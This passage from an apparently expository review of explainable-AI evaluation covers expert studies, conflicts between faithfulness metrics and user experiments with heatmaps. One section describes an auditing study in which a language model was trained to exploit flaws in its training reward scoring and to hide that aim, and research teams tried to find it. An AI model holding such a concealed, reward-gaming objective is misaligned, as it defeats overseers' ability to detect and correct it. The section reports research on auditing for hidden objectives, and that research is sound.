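The comparison with placebos is weak because all three analysts went through the conditions in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation method and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then, which could be why they were faster with random features than with SHAP.

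### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Explanations might be more valuable when a model is badly wrong, because they could reveal why. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some AI advice came from a standard model and some from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the advice with or without heatmaps showing what the model had relied on.

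| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The changes are relative to 73.0% accuracy without AI. Biased advice lowered accuracy much more than good advice raised it, and explanations did not clearly reduce the harm. The difference they made, about two points, is compatible with anything from a small additional harm to a benefit of about seven points. This study had far more participants than the fraud studies, so it is better evidence about clinicians in general. However, the clinicians judged written cases, whereas a doctor at the bedside could examine the patient or order another test.

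### When experts disagree

Measuring whether an explanation improves decisions requires knowing which decisions are right. A bank eventually learns that a payment was fraudulent, but in parts of medicine the only standard is another expert's opinion. Researchers often measure agreement between two experts with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

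A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. For instance, if two analysts each accept 77% of orders at random, they will agree on 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 = 65% of them. If they agree on 63%, kappa is slightly below zero, even though 63% may sound reasonable.

These figures are close to what Jesus and colleagues found when their analysts saw only the order details and the score. Average agreement was 63%, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was −0.02. Kappa was 0.53 with LIME but only 0.15 with SHAP. Only about one order in eight went to all three analysts, so these values are very uncertain.

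The study by Kraft and colleagues shows how disagreement can change a conclusion. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals. An AI model suggested where arousals began, and sometimes also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and heatmaps of the signals it had relied on. The scorers either had this help from the start or used it to check their completed work.

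Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts averaged about 0.1, so they agreed little more than they would by chance. Kraft and colleagues therefore used two standards. One was the original clinical scoring, which came from the same source as the model's training data. The other was a consensus they calculated from that scoring and the eight participants' unaided work.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which falls when scorers either miss arousals or mark false ones:

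F1 = 2 × correct marks / (2 × correct marks + false marks + missed arousals).

| Average F1 | Against the original scoring | Against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| The same scorers after checking the AI's suggestions | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

AI help clearly improved the scorers' work when measured against the original scoring. It made no difference when measured against the consensus, because the scorers found more of the true arousals but also accepted more false ones. The AI had moved them towards the habits of the people who labelled its training data. A study that used only the original scoring would have reported a large improvement and missed this alternative explanation.

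The evidence for the explanations themselves is weaker. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI to check their work. To calculate this, they divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's F1 on the same recording. But each condition used a different patient, and the AI did worse on both recordings that came with explanations.

| Condition | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
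|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Checking, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| From the start, suggestions only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

When scorers had help from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54 compared with 0.58), but the ratio of their F1 to the AI's was higher because the AI's F1 had fallen further. In the checking conditions, the scorers' own F1 rose by about 13%, and the rest of the 30% increase in the ratio came from a lower AI F1. Even the 13% may reflect an easier recording. A fairer design would have shown the same recording to some scorers with explanations and to others without them.

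The explanations also made sessions longer. When scorers checked their work, the median session took 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. When they had help from the start, it took 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. Scorers still rated the AI's usefulness at 9.0 out of 10 with explanations and 7.4 without, and seven of the eight would use the system as it was or with minor changes.

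One scorer praised the AI for marking 95% of arousals correctly, but accepted many of its false suggestions and had the lowest F1 of all against the consensus. Even an expert's opinion of an explanation cannot replace measuring its effect.

### Experts on AI itself

For some explanation methods, the relevant experts are AI researchers, whose real task is to find out whether a model has learned something dangerous. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) turned this task into an experiment called an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four research teams then tried to discover the aim.

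Three of the four teams found the model's aim. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the aim.

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden objective in a model, so they can check whether a team has found it. Studies of explanations usually have no such known answer. An explanation that only looks convincing should not help a team find the objective. But this game didn't isolate the value of explanation methods, because the successful teams could also search the training data. With only four teams, skill may also have affected the result. To compare two interpretability tools, researchers would need many models with different hidden objectives,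 and teams with equal access to everything except the tool being tested.

### Small samples, high costs and single sites

Critics of expert studies object that too few people take part. Three analysts cannot represent a profession, and 500 decisions from three people are less informative than 500 from 500 people. Amarasinghe and colleagues reply that they randomly assigned orders, not analysts, to conditions, and checked that differences between the analysts did not account for the results. The three were also the only analysts available for this work, so the study covered everyone at the retailer who would have used the explanations. It could not show whether explanations would help less experienced analysts elsewhere.

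Expert involvement doesn't guarantee a good experiment either. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Most had ten or fewer participants, and in 24 papers the professionals mainly gave their opinion of the explanations and made no decisions about patients. Twenty-nine papers included no test of whether their results could be due to chance, and none of the 42 had a plan registered in advance. Nevertheless, 21 papers reported a positive effect and 14 a mixed one. In the review's breakdown of results, only two papers aimed to compare AI advice with and without explanations, which is the comparison that matters most.

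Experts are also expensive and hard to recruit. Kraft and colleagues paid each scorer €300 for about five and a half hours, or €2,400 in total, while Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a study with 50 lay people. Many sleep experts refused to take part because they feared that AI would replace them or did not want to give away their knowledge.

But a useless explanation can take up more staff time than the experiment that shows it is useless. The retailer's data covered 231,362 orders over eight weeks, and about 15% of them had scores that called for review. SHAP added 16 seconds per review, which would come to about 150 hours of staff time over that period. The whole second experiment involved 3,500 decisions at about a minute each, or roughly 60 hours.

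Results from expert studies may apply only to the setting studied. The fraud study tested one retailer, one model and one form of explanation, on orders the model was uncertain about. Conditions can also change within a company. The analysts said managers regularly change their priorities, for example during busy sales periods. One analyst also found the experiment less stressful than normal work because there were fewer orders to review.

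Amarasinghe and colleagues offer their design as a template for other settings. A local result may be enough for an organisation deciding whether to show explanations to its own staff. A researcher who claims a method helps experts in general would need to repeat the experiment with other tasks, models and organisations.

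## Do automated metrics agree with one another?

The same deletion metric can favour either of two methods, depending on what replaces the removed features. In the earlier four-feature example, removing a feature meant setting it to zero, and method A scored better than method B. Suppose the researcher instead replaces each removed feature with its average in the training data. The methods' rankings of the features stay the same (1, 2, 3, 4 for A and 3, 1, 2, 4 for B), but some of the model's outputs change.

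| Features removed | Output with zeros | Output with averages |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1, 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| all | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With averages, the area for A is ¼ × (0.825 + 0.675 + 0.35 + 0.075) = 0.481, and the area for B is ¼ × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.075) = 0.344. A lower area is better, so B wins. For the same model and explanations, A won with zeros, by 0.294 to 0.419.

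### Why the replacement value matters

Suppose the model assesses loan applicants and feature 1 is age. No applicant in the training data was zero years old, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 when age is set to zero may be a reaction to an unusual input. Setting age to the average, which is an ordinary value, lowers the output only to 0.75.

Replacing a feature's value with the average can also cause problems. Giving a 25-year-old the average work experience of all applicants may describe a person who could not exist. If an applicant's income is already average, the replacement changes nothing, so income looks unimportant even if the model depends on it heavily.

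Some models react to unrealistic inputs more than others. Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt four types of model from their partial dependence curves, using synthetic data in which the features had a correlation of 0.85. Drawing such a curve means giving every case the same value for one feature, which at this correlation creates many combinations that almost never occur. The curves reproduced two tree-based models well (R² of 0.885 and 0.905), but did much worse for a neural network (0.541) and a support vector machine (0.623). Selbæk and Hammer suggest that tree models can only return values they learned from real cases, while the other two extrapolate, but did not test this directly.

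One response is to choose the replacement values that lower performance least, as Saifullah and colleagues did for their document models. They reasoned that every replacement removes the information, so any extra loss of performance probably comes from the input looking unusual. For one model, this meant replacing image content with the average image and text with a special marker for a hidden word. But a replacement that left some of the information in place would also lower performance less, so this procedure could select one that removes too little.

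### How closely the rankings agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two metrics with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both metrics put the explanation methods in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For n methods without ties, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

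Suppose one metric ranks four methods in the order SHAP, accumulated local effects, partial dependence, LIME, and another puts SHAP third and moves the next two up a place. The squared rank differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The two metrics put different methods first despite this positive correlation.

An early study by Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, to metrics for saliency maps. It found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

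Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement. They compared how different correctness metrics ranked their 13 explanation methods. Five metrics correlated strongly with one another, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a score similar to the deletion area. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other correctness metric.

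Monotonicity gives a score of 1 if the model's output moves steadily in one direction as features are removed in order, and 0 if the output ever reverses. Small fluctuations can cause a reversal, so most explanations scored 0 and the metric did not separate good methods from bad ones. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except two that read importance from the model's attention weights. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for their setting.

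The strong correlations also call for caution, because the correlated metrics all removed features, using the same feature groups and replacement values. If a replacement value produced strange inputs, it could distort all of these metrics in the same direction, and they would still agree. Occlusion, which performed best overall, also removes features and used the same replacement values, so agreement between the metrics does not rule out a shared bias in its favour.

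Some of the agreement may also come from the simplest gradient methods, which ranked near the bottom on most metrics. Their low rankings raise the correlations even if the metrics disagree about the leading methods. Many differences between methods were too small to be statistically significant, so chance can decide which of two nearly tied methods ranks higher.

Selbæk and Hammer compared their own metric, which scores an explanation by how well it can rebuild the model's predictions, with five established ones. They used each metric to rank four explanation methods: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. They repeated this across 13 datasets, 4 types of model and 20 ways of splitting each dataset into training and test data, which gives 1,040 comparisons.

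| Established metric | Average correlation within a comparison | Correlation with all results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.452 | 0.628 |
| Infidelity | 0.433 | 0.120 |
| Max-sensitivity (stability) | 0.035 | −0.237 |
| Sparseness (how unequal the scores are) | 0.012 | 0.190 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 0.003 | −0.090 |

The first column of correlations matters more for choosing a method, because it compares explanations of the same model on the same data. Pooling the results also compares explanations of different models. The size of the infidelity error can depend on the model and the data, which may be why infidelity's correlation falls from 0.433 to 0.120 when the results are pooled.

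Even at the two highest average correlations, 0.452 and 0.433, metrics could often rank different explanation methods first. The near-zero correlations are less surprising, since stability, sparseness and complexity don't measure correctness. The published margins of error, about 0.03 either way, are probably too small, because the 1,040 comparisons reuse the same 13 datasets.

The two papers also report different results for infidelity. On Selbæk and Hammer's tabular data, it agreed with their metric about as well as faithfulness correlation did, but it barely distinguished the explanation methods on Saifullah and colleagues' documents. Selbæk and Hammer added random noise with a standard deviation one-fifth that of each feature, while Saifullah and colleagues added noise separately to text, layout and images. The models and data also differed, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.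 Still, metrics with the same name may work in one setting and be useless in another.

### Two metrics for free-text explanations

The disagreement is at least as serious for explanations in ordinary language. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had four language models explain their answers to questions from six datasets, then used two metrics to label each explanation faithful or unfaithful.

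The first metric averages three scores:

- The model writes questions based on its explanation, and the score depends on whether the explanation can answer them.

- The model rewrites the explanation to support another answer, and the score depends on whether its prediction changes.

- The model names the most important words in the question. The researchers remove these words and check whether it recognises that it no longer has enough information.

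The second metric makes a small edit to the explanation so that it supports another answer. The model then answers the original question in a new session, with the edited explanation as context. If the model switches to that other answer, the explanation counts as faithful.

On average, the two metrics gave opposite labels to 50.4% of the explanations, about as often as two coin flips would disagree. The rate ranged from 35.8% to 67.2%, depending on the model and dataset. The metrics disagreed this often even though the second closely resembles one of the three parts of the first.

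The disagreement rate depends partly on the cut-off that Dhaini and colleagues chose. The first metric gives a score between 0 and 1, and they labelled the top quarter of scores in each dataset faithful. However, their counts don't fit a strict top quarter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 119 out of 250 explanations (48%) were faithful by the first metric but not by the second, which is already more than a quarter. Tied scores at the cut-off might explain this.

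On GSM8K, the first metric was simply more lenient, since on average only 10 explanations were faithful by the second metric alone. It was also more lenient for all four models on two other datasets, but on the remaining three, the more lenient metric depended on the model. For logical expressions, 130 of the larger Llama model's explanations were faithful only by the first metric and 19 only by the second. For GPT-4o-mini, the counts were 28 and 90. The direction of disagreement is therefore not always consistent across models within a dataset, although Dhaini and colleagues describe it that way. Making one metric stricter would not correct for the difference on every dataset.

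The choice of metric also affected how often models answered new questions correctly when Dhaini and colleagues put some of the explanations into prompts as worked examples. With randomly chosen explanations, Mistral-7B, a small model, solved 48.7% of the GSM8K problems. Choosing the explanations that scored best on the first metric lowered this by 5.7 percentage points, and choosing the best on the second lowered it by 40.5 points. These results do not show which metric is the better test of faithfulness, because an explanation can help a model solve new problems without describing how the model solved the original one.

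### Testing metrics on damaged explanations

When two metrics disagree, one way to find out whether one of them is wrong is to test both on explanations whose order of quality is already known. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* called for such tests and introduced a tool for them, MetaQuantus.

Selbæk and Hammer ran a test of this kind by deliberately damaging explanations. They added random noise to each curve, at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the size of the curve's own variation. They also shuffled the values along each curve, as in the earlier check of their own metric. A good metric should rate the original explanation above the damaged one every time, while random ratings would do so half the time.

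| Metric | Prefers original to slight noise (0.5) | Prefers original to heavy noise (2) | Prefers original to shuffled version | Average over all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilding the model | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
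| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

Infidelity usually ranked the worthless shuffled explanation higher. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the metric's focus on the size of the explanation's scores, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity ranked the damaged version higher in every test, because noise tends to inflate a few features and make the explanation look more concentrated. This doesn't mean the two metrics are broken, since they measure simplicity, but a benchmark that averages them with correctness metrics could give damaged explanations better scores.

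Passing the test is not enough either. Max-sensitivity detected damage in almost 96% of cases, but it measures only stability. Faithfulness correlation and the rebuilding metric both passed easily, but their rankings of the four undamaged methods had an average correlation of only 0.452. Telling an explanation from a damaged copy of itself is much easier than choosing the better of two reasonable explanations, which is what researchers usually need to do.

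The test may also favour some metrics, because Selbæk and Hammer damaged the curves, and their own metric is calculated directly from those curves. They acknowledge that damaging the original SHAP or LIME scores instead might have produced a different ranking.

Researchers can also test metrics on transparent models, where they know the correct explanation. Selbæk and Hammer cite a study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several widely used metrics failed to give correct scores on such models. This is strong evidence against those metrics, since the failure can't be blamed on a complicated model or an unknown answer. Passing the test would be weaker evidence in a metric's favor, since the metric might still fail on a large neural network.

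### Raising a score without improving the explanation

A metric's faults matter more once researchers compete on it, because a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target (Goodhart's law). For example, a developer could often improve an explanation's complexity score by adding noise to the explanation.

Developers can also raise a score by changing the model. In the earlier film review, removing the word "superb" lowered the model's output from 0.95 to 0.85, so comprehensiveness was 0.10. A developer could train the model to output 0.05 whenever a single word is missing. Real reviews have no missing words, so the model would classify them as before, and the explanation would still highlight "superb", but comprehensiveness would rise to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Removing a random word would reveal the manipulation, because it would lower the output just as much. A model that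 responds oddly to missing words could produce the same inflated score by accident.

### Whether metrics test different claims

Shanklin and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement. They argue that an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but that an attribution or a set of highlighted words doesn't specify which claim it makes. Highlighting two words could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they alone are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so the two metrics can disagree without either being wrong.

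Their paper expresses eight metrics in a common form, in which a metric consists of three choices: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way to combine the results. It then sorts the metrics into three groups:

- Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the scores predict or track changes in the output.

- Comprehensiveness and deletion-style metrics test whether disturbing the important features changes the output.

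- Sufficiency and insertion test whether the important features are enough to support the output. A related metric in this group tests whether the output stays the same when the other features change.

They use credit decisions to illustrate the problem. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons. Suppose a model's risk score for an applicant is 9.5 points above that of an approved reference applicant. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together.

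Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that uses Shapley values, which split the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to credit history and 2 to credit use. A notice with two reasons would therefore name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons it names. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

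The same numbers also show how comprehensiveness and sufficiency come apart.

| Two reasons in the notice | Points removed by correcting both | Points produced by these two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments and credit use | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The second notice does better on comprehensiveness, because correcting credit use removes the whole joint effect. The first does better on sufficiency, because credit use adds nothing without the short credit history. Both calculations are correct and use the same model, applicant and reference values. Better reference values would not remove this kind of disagreement.

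However, metrics that test different claims do not always rank explanation methods differently. Shanklin and colleagues put sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and deletion-style metrics in three separate groups, but Saifullah and colleagues found that these metrics correlated strongly. They also found no correlation between infidelity and faithfulness correlation, which belong to the same group. The groups explain why two metrics can conflict, but they are a poor guide to which ones will.

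The argument also doesn't justify every disagreement. Monotonicity gave most explanations a score of 0, and infidelity usually scored shuffled explanations better than the originals. Those results aren't useful for testing any claim. Shanklin and colleagues do not deny that some metrics are unreliable, but they point out that even a reliable metric may test the wrong claim. The paper does not cover free-text explanations or metrics that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

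The intended claim can help settle technical choices, including the replacement value. A rejection notice should explain why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving them. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, and one example in the official guidance does something similar. If the model in the deletion example decided loans, this would be a reason to replace the removed features with a barely approved applicant's values rather than with zeros or averages. The researcher would then have to recalculate both areas, and either method could score better.

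## Do automated metrics predict what people can do?

When two metrics rank explanation methods differently, experiments with people might show which ranking to trust. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) describes a test in which researchers would give people heatmaps from several methods, rank the methods by how well people then predict a network's output, and compare this ranking with each metric's. If a metric's ranking usually matched, the metric could replace many experiments with people. The paper also describes an obstacle. Existing user studies seemed to show that heatmaps do little for people's understanding, and if no method helps, there are no differences in people's performance for a metric to predict.

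### Faces with hidden pixels

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people partly masked photographs of happy and angry faces. The plain gradient, LRP and Guided Backpropagation each ranked the pixels by their importance to a network that recognises emotions. Participants saw the top 5% of pixels, then the top 6%, and so on up to 60%. Each time, they said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they did not know. The researchers also gave the masked photographs to the network and measured its errors, a test similar to the insertion metric.

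People did best with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the plain gradient. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The network's errors gave no stable ranking, and at most visibility levels the methods did not differ significantly.

The full title of Biessmann and Refiano's paper calls the two kinds of metric "not correlated", but they report no correlation coefficient. A coefficient would not be useful with only three methods, because three methods can be ranked in only six ways, and two unrelated rankings would have a one-in-six chance of being identical.

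The human task also had little to do with the network, because participants named the emotion instead of predicting the network's answer. A smile is easy to recognise from its edges, so a method could score well in the human task by outlining the face, even if the network relied on something else.

### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 161 lay people on everyday photographs and 159 on pictures of dog breeds. Participants saw a picture with a network's label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw one of the following:

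- a heatmap from GradCAM

- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its answer high

- a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, from a separate program that ignores the classifier

- three similar pictures from the training data.

On everyday photographs, people were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, between 72.1% and 73.9% with a heatmap, and 76.1% with similar pictures. The three heatmap groups did not differ significantly, even though one kind of heatmap did not depend on the classifier. On dog pictures, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%.

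The researchers then measured how well each GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmap overlapped with a box that a person had drawn around the object. They used three overlap scores, including intersection over union, and correlated each with people's accuracy on the same picture. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on everyday photographs. The correlations for GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets were between −0.12 and 0.07. Baer and colleagues summarise this as "no relationship", which is slightly too strong, but even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

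These results are weak evidence about metrics in general. Overlap with a hand-drawn box measures plausibility, so the study did not test deletion or any other correctness metric. The correlations also cover only pictures that the network had labelled correctly, so the right response was always to accept the label. A convincing heatmap could help people accept correct labels but also lead them to accept wrong ones.

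Noise may also have lowered the correlations. Given the number of participants and questions, each combination of picture and explanation received only about two answers. If the true share of correct answers averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between pictures, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.22 with two answers per picture.

### Learning to predict a classifier

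Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, came closer to running the test of rankings described above. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Most also saw heatmaps from one of six methods while studying. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, no one saw the explanations while predicting.

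The study covered three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the image background. In the second, a classifier separated leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used pictures of red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused. For the huskies and foxes, the researchers also balanced the classifier's right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal had done.

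The score for each method was

utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them.

For example, after the first session with huskies and wolves, people who had studied with GradCAM correctly predicted 77.6% of the classifier's outputs, compared with 55.7% for people without explanations. GradCAM's utility was therefore 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. The table combines the three sessions. Bold marks methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

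| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

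Colin and colleagues plotted utility against deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relation. Some of the methods that helped people least had among the best deletion scores. Insertion and μFidelity (a form of faithfulness correlation) predicted utility no better.

With only six methods per task, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a fairly strong correlation, and the negative trend is not good evidence that more correct explanations are less useful.

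The table suggests another reason why one ranking may not work for every task. GradCAM was the best method for huskies and wolves but did not clearly help with leaves. Its maps are coarse, which suits a classifier that relies on a snowy background but not one that relies on the veins or edge of a leaf. The plain gradient, which gives finer but noisier maps, did much better with leaves.

Colin and colleagues also tried an automated measure of how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes look to people. For huskies and wolves, it predicted almost perfectly how the methods ranked by helpfulness, and methods with less similar highlights helped more. For the foxes, the highlights looked alike with every method. The researchers suggest that heatmaps fail in such cases because they show where to look but not which feature matters there. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, people can't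 tell from it whether their shape or their colour matters.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it while looking for the cause of the failure, and one result doesn't fit. On the leaves, the highlights from Integrated Gradients looked as similar to one another as any on the foxes, yet the method helped people significantly. Still, the overall result shows that an automated measure might predict human performance without measuring correctness.

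### Why comparing methods does not isolate correctness

Baer and colleagues also cite a comparison of three saliency methods by Kares and colleagues, in which the best method depended on whether it was judged by ratings, task performance or automated metrics. The 175 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, used GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME maps to estimate how accurate a classifier was. Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, but people performed best with GradCAM. Some metrics were associated with people's accuracy, though sometimes in the opposite direction to what one would expect.

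GradCAM's advantage with people might come entirely from readability, not correctness. It draws smooth areas of colour, which people may find easier to read than the thin edges drawn by Guided Backpropagation or the separate patches highlighted by LIME. If a more correct map is harder to read, the two effects can cancel out, and correctness will seem not to matter.

Baer and colleagues raise this objection to all such comparisons, and add that the methods' metric scores were often close together. A small difference in correctness may affect people too little to detect, even if a large difference would matter a great deal.

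Other researchers have varied the correctness of explanations directly, but they compared only correct explanations with incorrect ones. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which misleading explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Studies of architectural styles and logic puzzles had similar results. But these studies measured how well people did the task with the AI's help, so the harm could have come from misplaced trust rather than from misunderstanding the AI. Participants could also sometimes see for themselves that an explanation was wrong.

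### Changing only correctness

Baer and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them curves made of 200 points. Most of each curve was random, but the researchers had added a peak or a valley 30 points wide somewhere along it. The simulated AI answered "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made the added one hard to find without help.

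A heatmap marked the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used, but not whether that part was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to work out the rule. For the group with fully correct explanations, the heatmap covered the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways until it overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same.

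Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right. They then made 20 more predictions without feedback, and the score was the share they got right. Guessing would give 50%.

| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
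| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

The researchers chose five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether lower correctness reduced accuracy and whether they could rule out a reduction of 10 percentage points or more, meaning at least two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
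| 85% and 100% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% and 100% | −14.6 points | −22.2 to −7.0 | Lower |
| 55% and 100% | −16.5 points | −24.0 to −9.0 | Lower |
| 70% and 85% | −8.1 points | −14.2 to −1.9 | Lower |
| 55% and 70% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

This is the best evidence here that correctness affects what people can do, because participants were randomly assigned heatmaps that differed only in position. Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, and many others stayed close to guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

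Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, but a steady decline in performance that stops near 50%, the level of guessing, would fit the data about as well. At 70% correctness, people were only 4.4 points better than guessing, so a further fall of 10 points would have required them to do worse than guessing. The lack of a further decline may mean only that performance had almost no room to fall. Above 70%, the estimated losses were similar, at 6.6 points from 100% to 85% and 8.1 points from 85% to 70%.

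The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the 70% heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. Because the researchers set correctness by moving the heatmap, they did not test whether deletion or any similar metric would have detected the difference.

### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, studied a kind of explanation that the other experiments leave out. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated people's obesity levels, or predicted heart disease. Each of 167 participants saw 12 of them. They rated how accurate the prediction seemed, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five ratings into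 an overall score and compared the ratings with seven metrics:

- the number of features changed

- the total size of the change

- the distance between the altered case and real cases in the training data

- how unrelated the changed features are to one another

- the confidence of two different models that the altered case belongs to the new class

- whether the altered case lies closer to the new class than to any other (the trust score)

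- how much of the original prediction's SHAP importance belongs to the changed features.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score was significantly related to the overall rating, with a correlation of 0.307. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. But the correlations differed greatly between datasets. For mushrooms, four metrics, including the number of changed features, had significant negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity levels, three metrics had positive correlations, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

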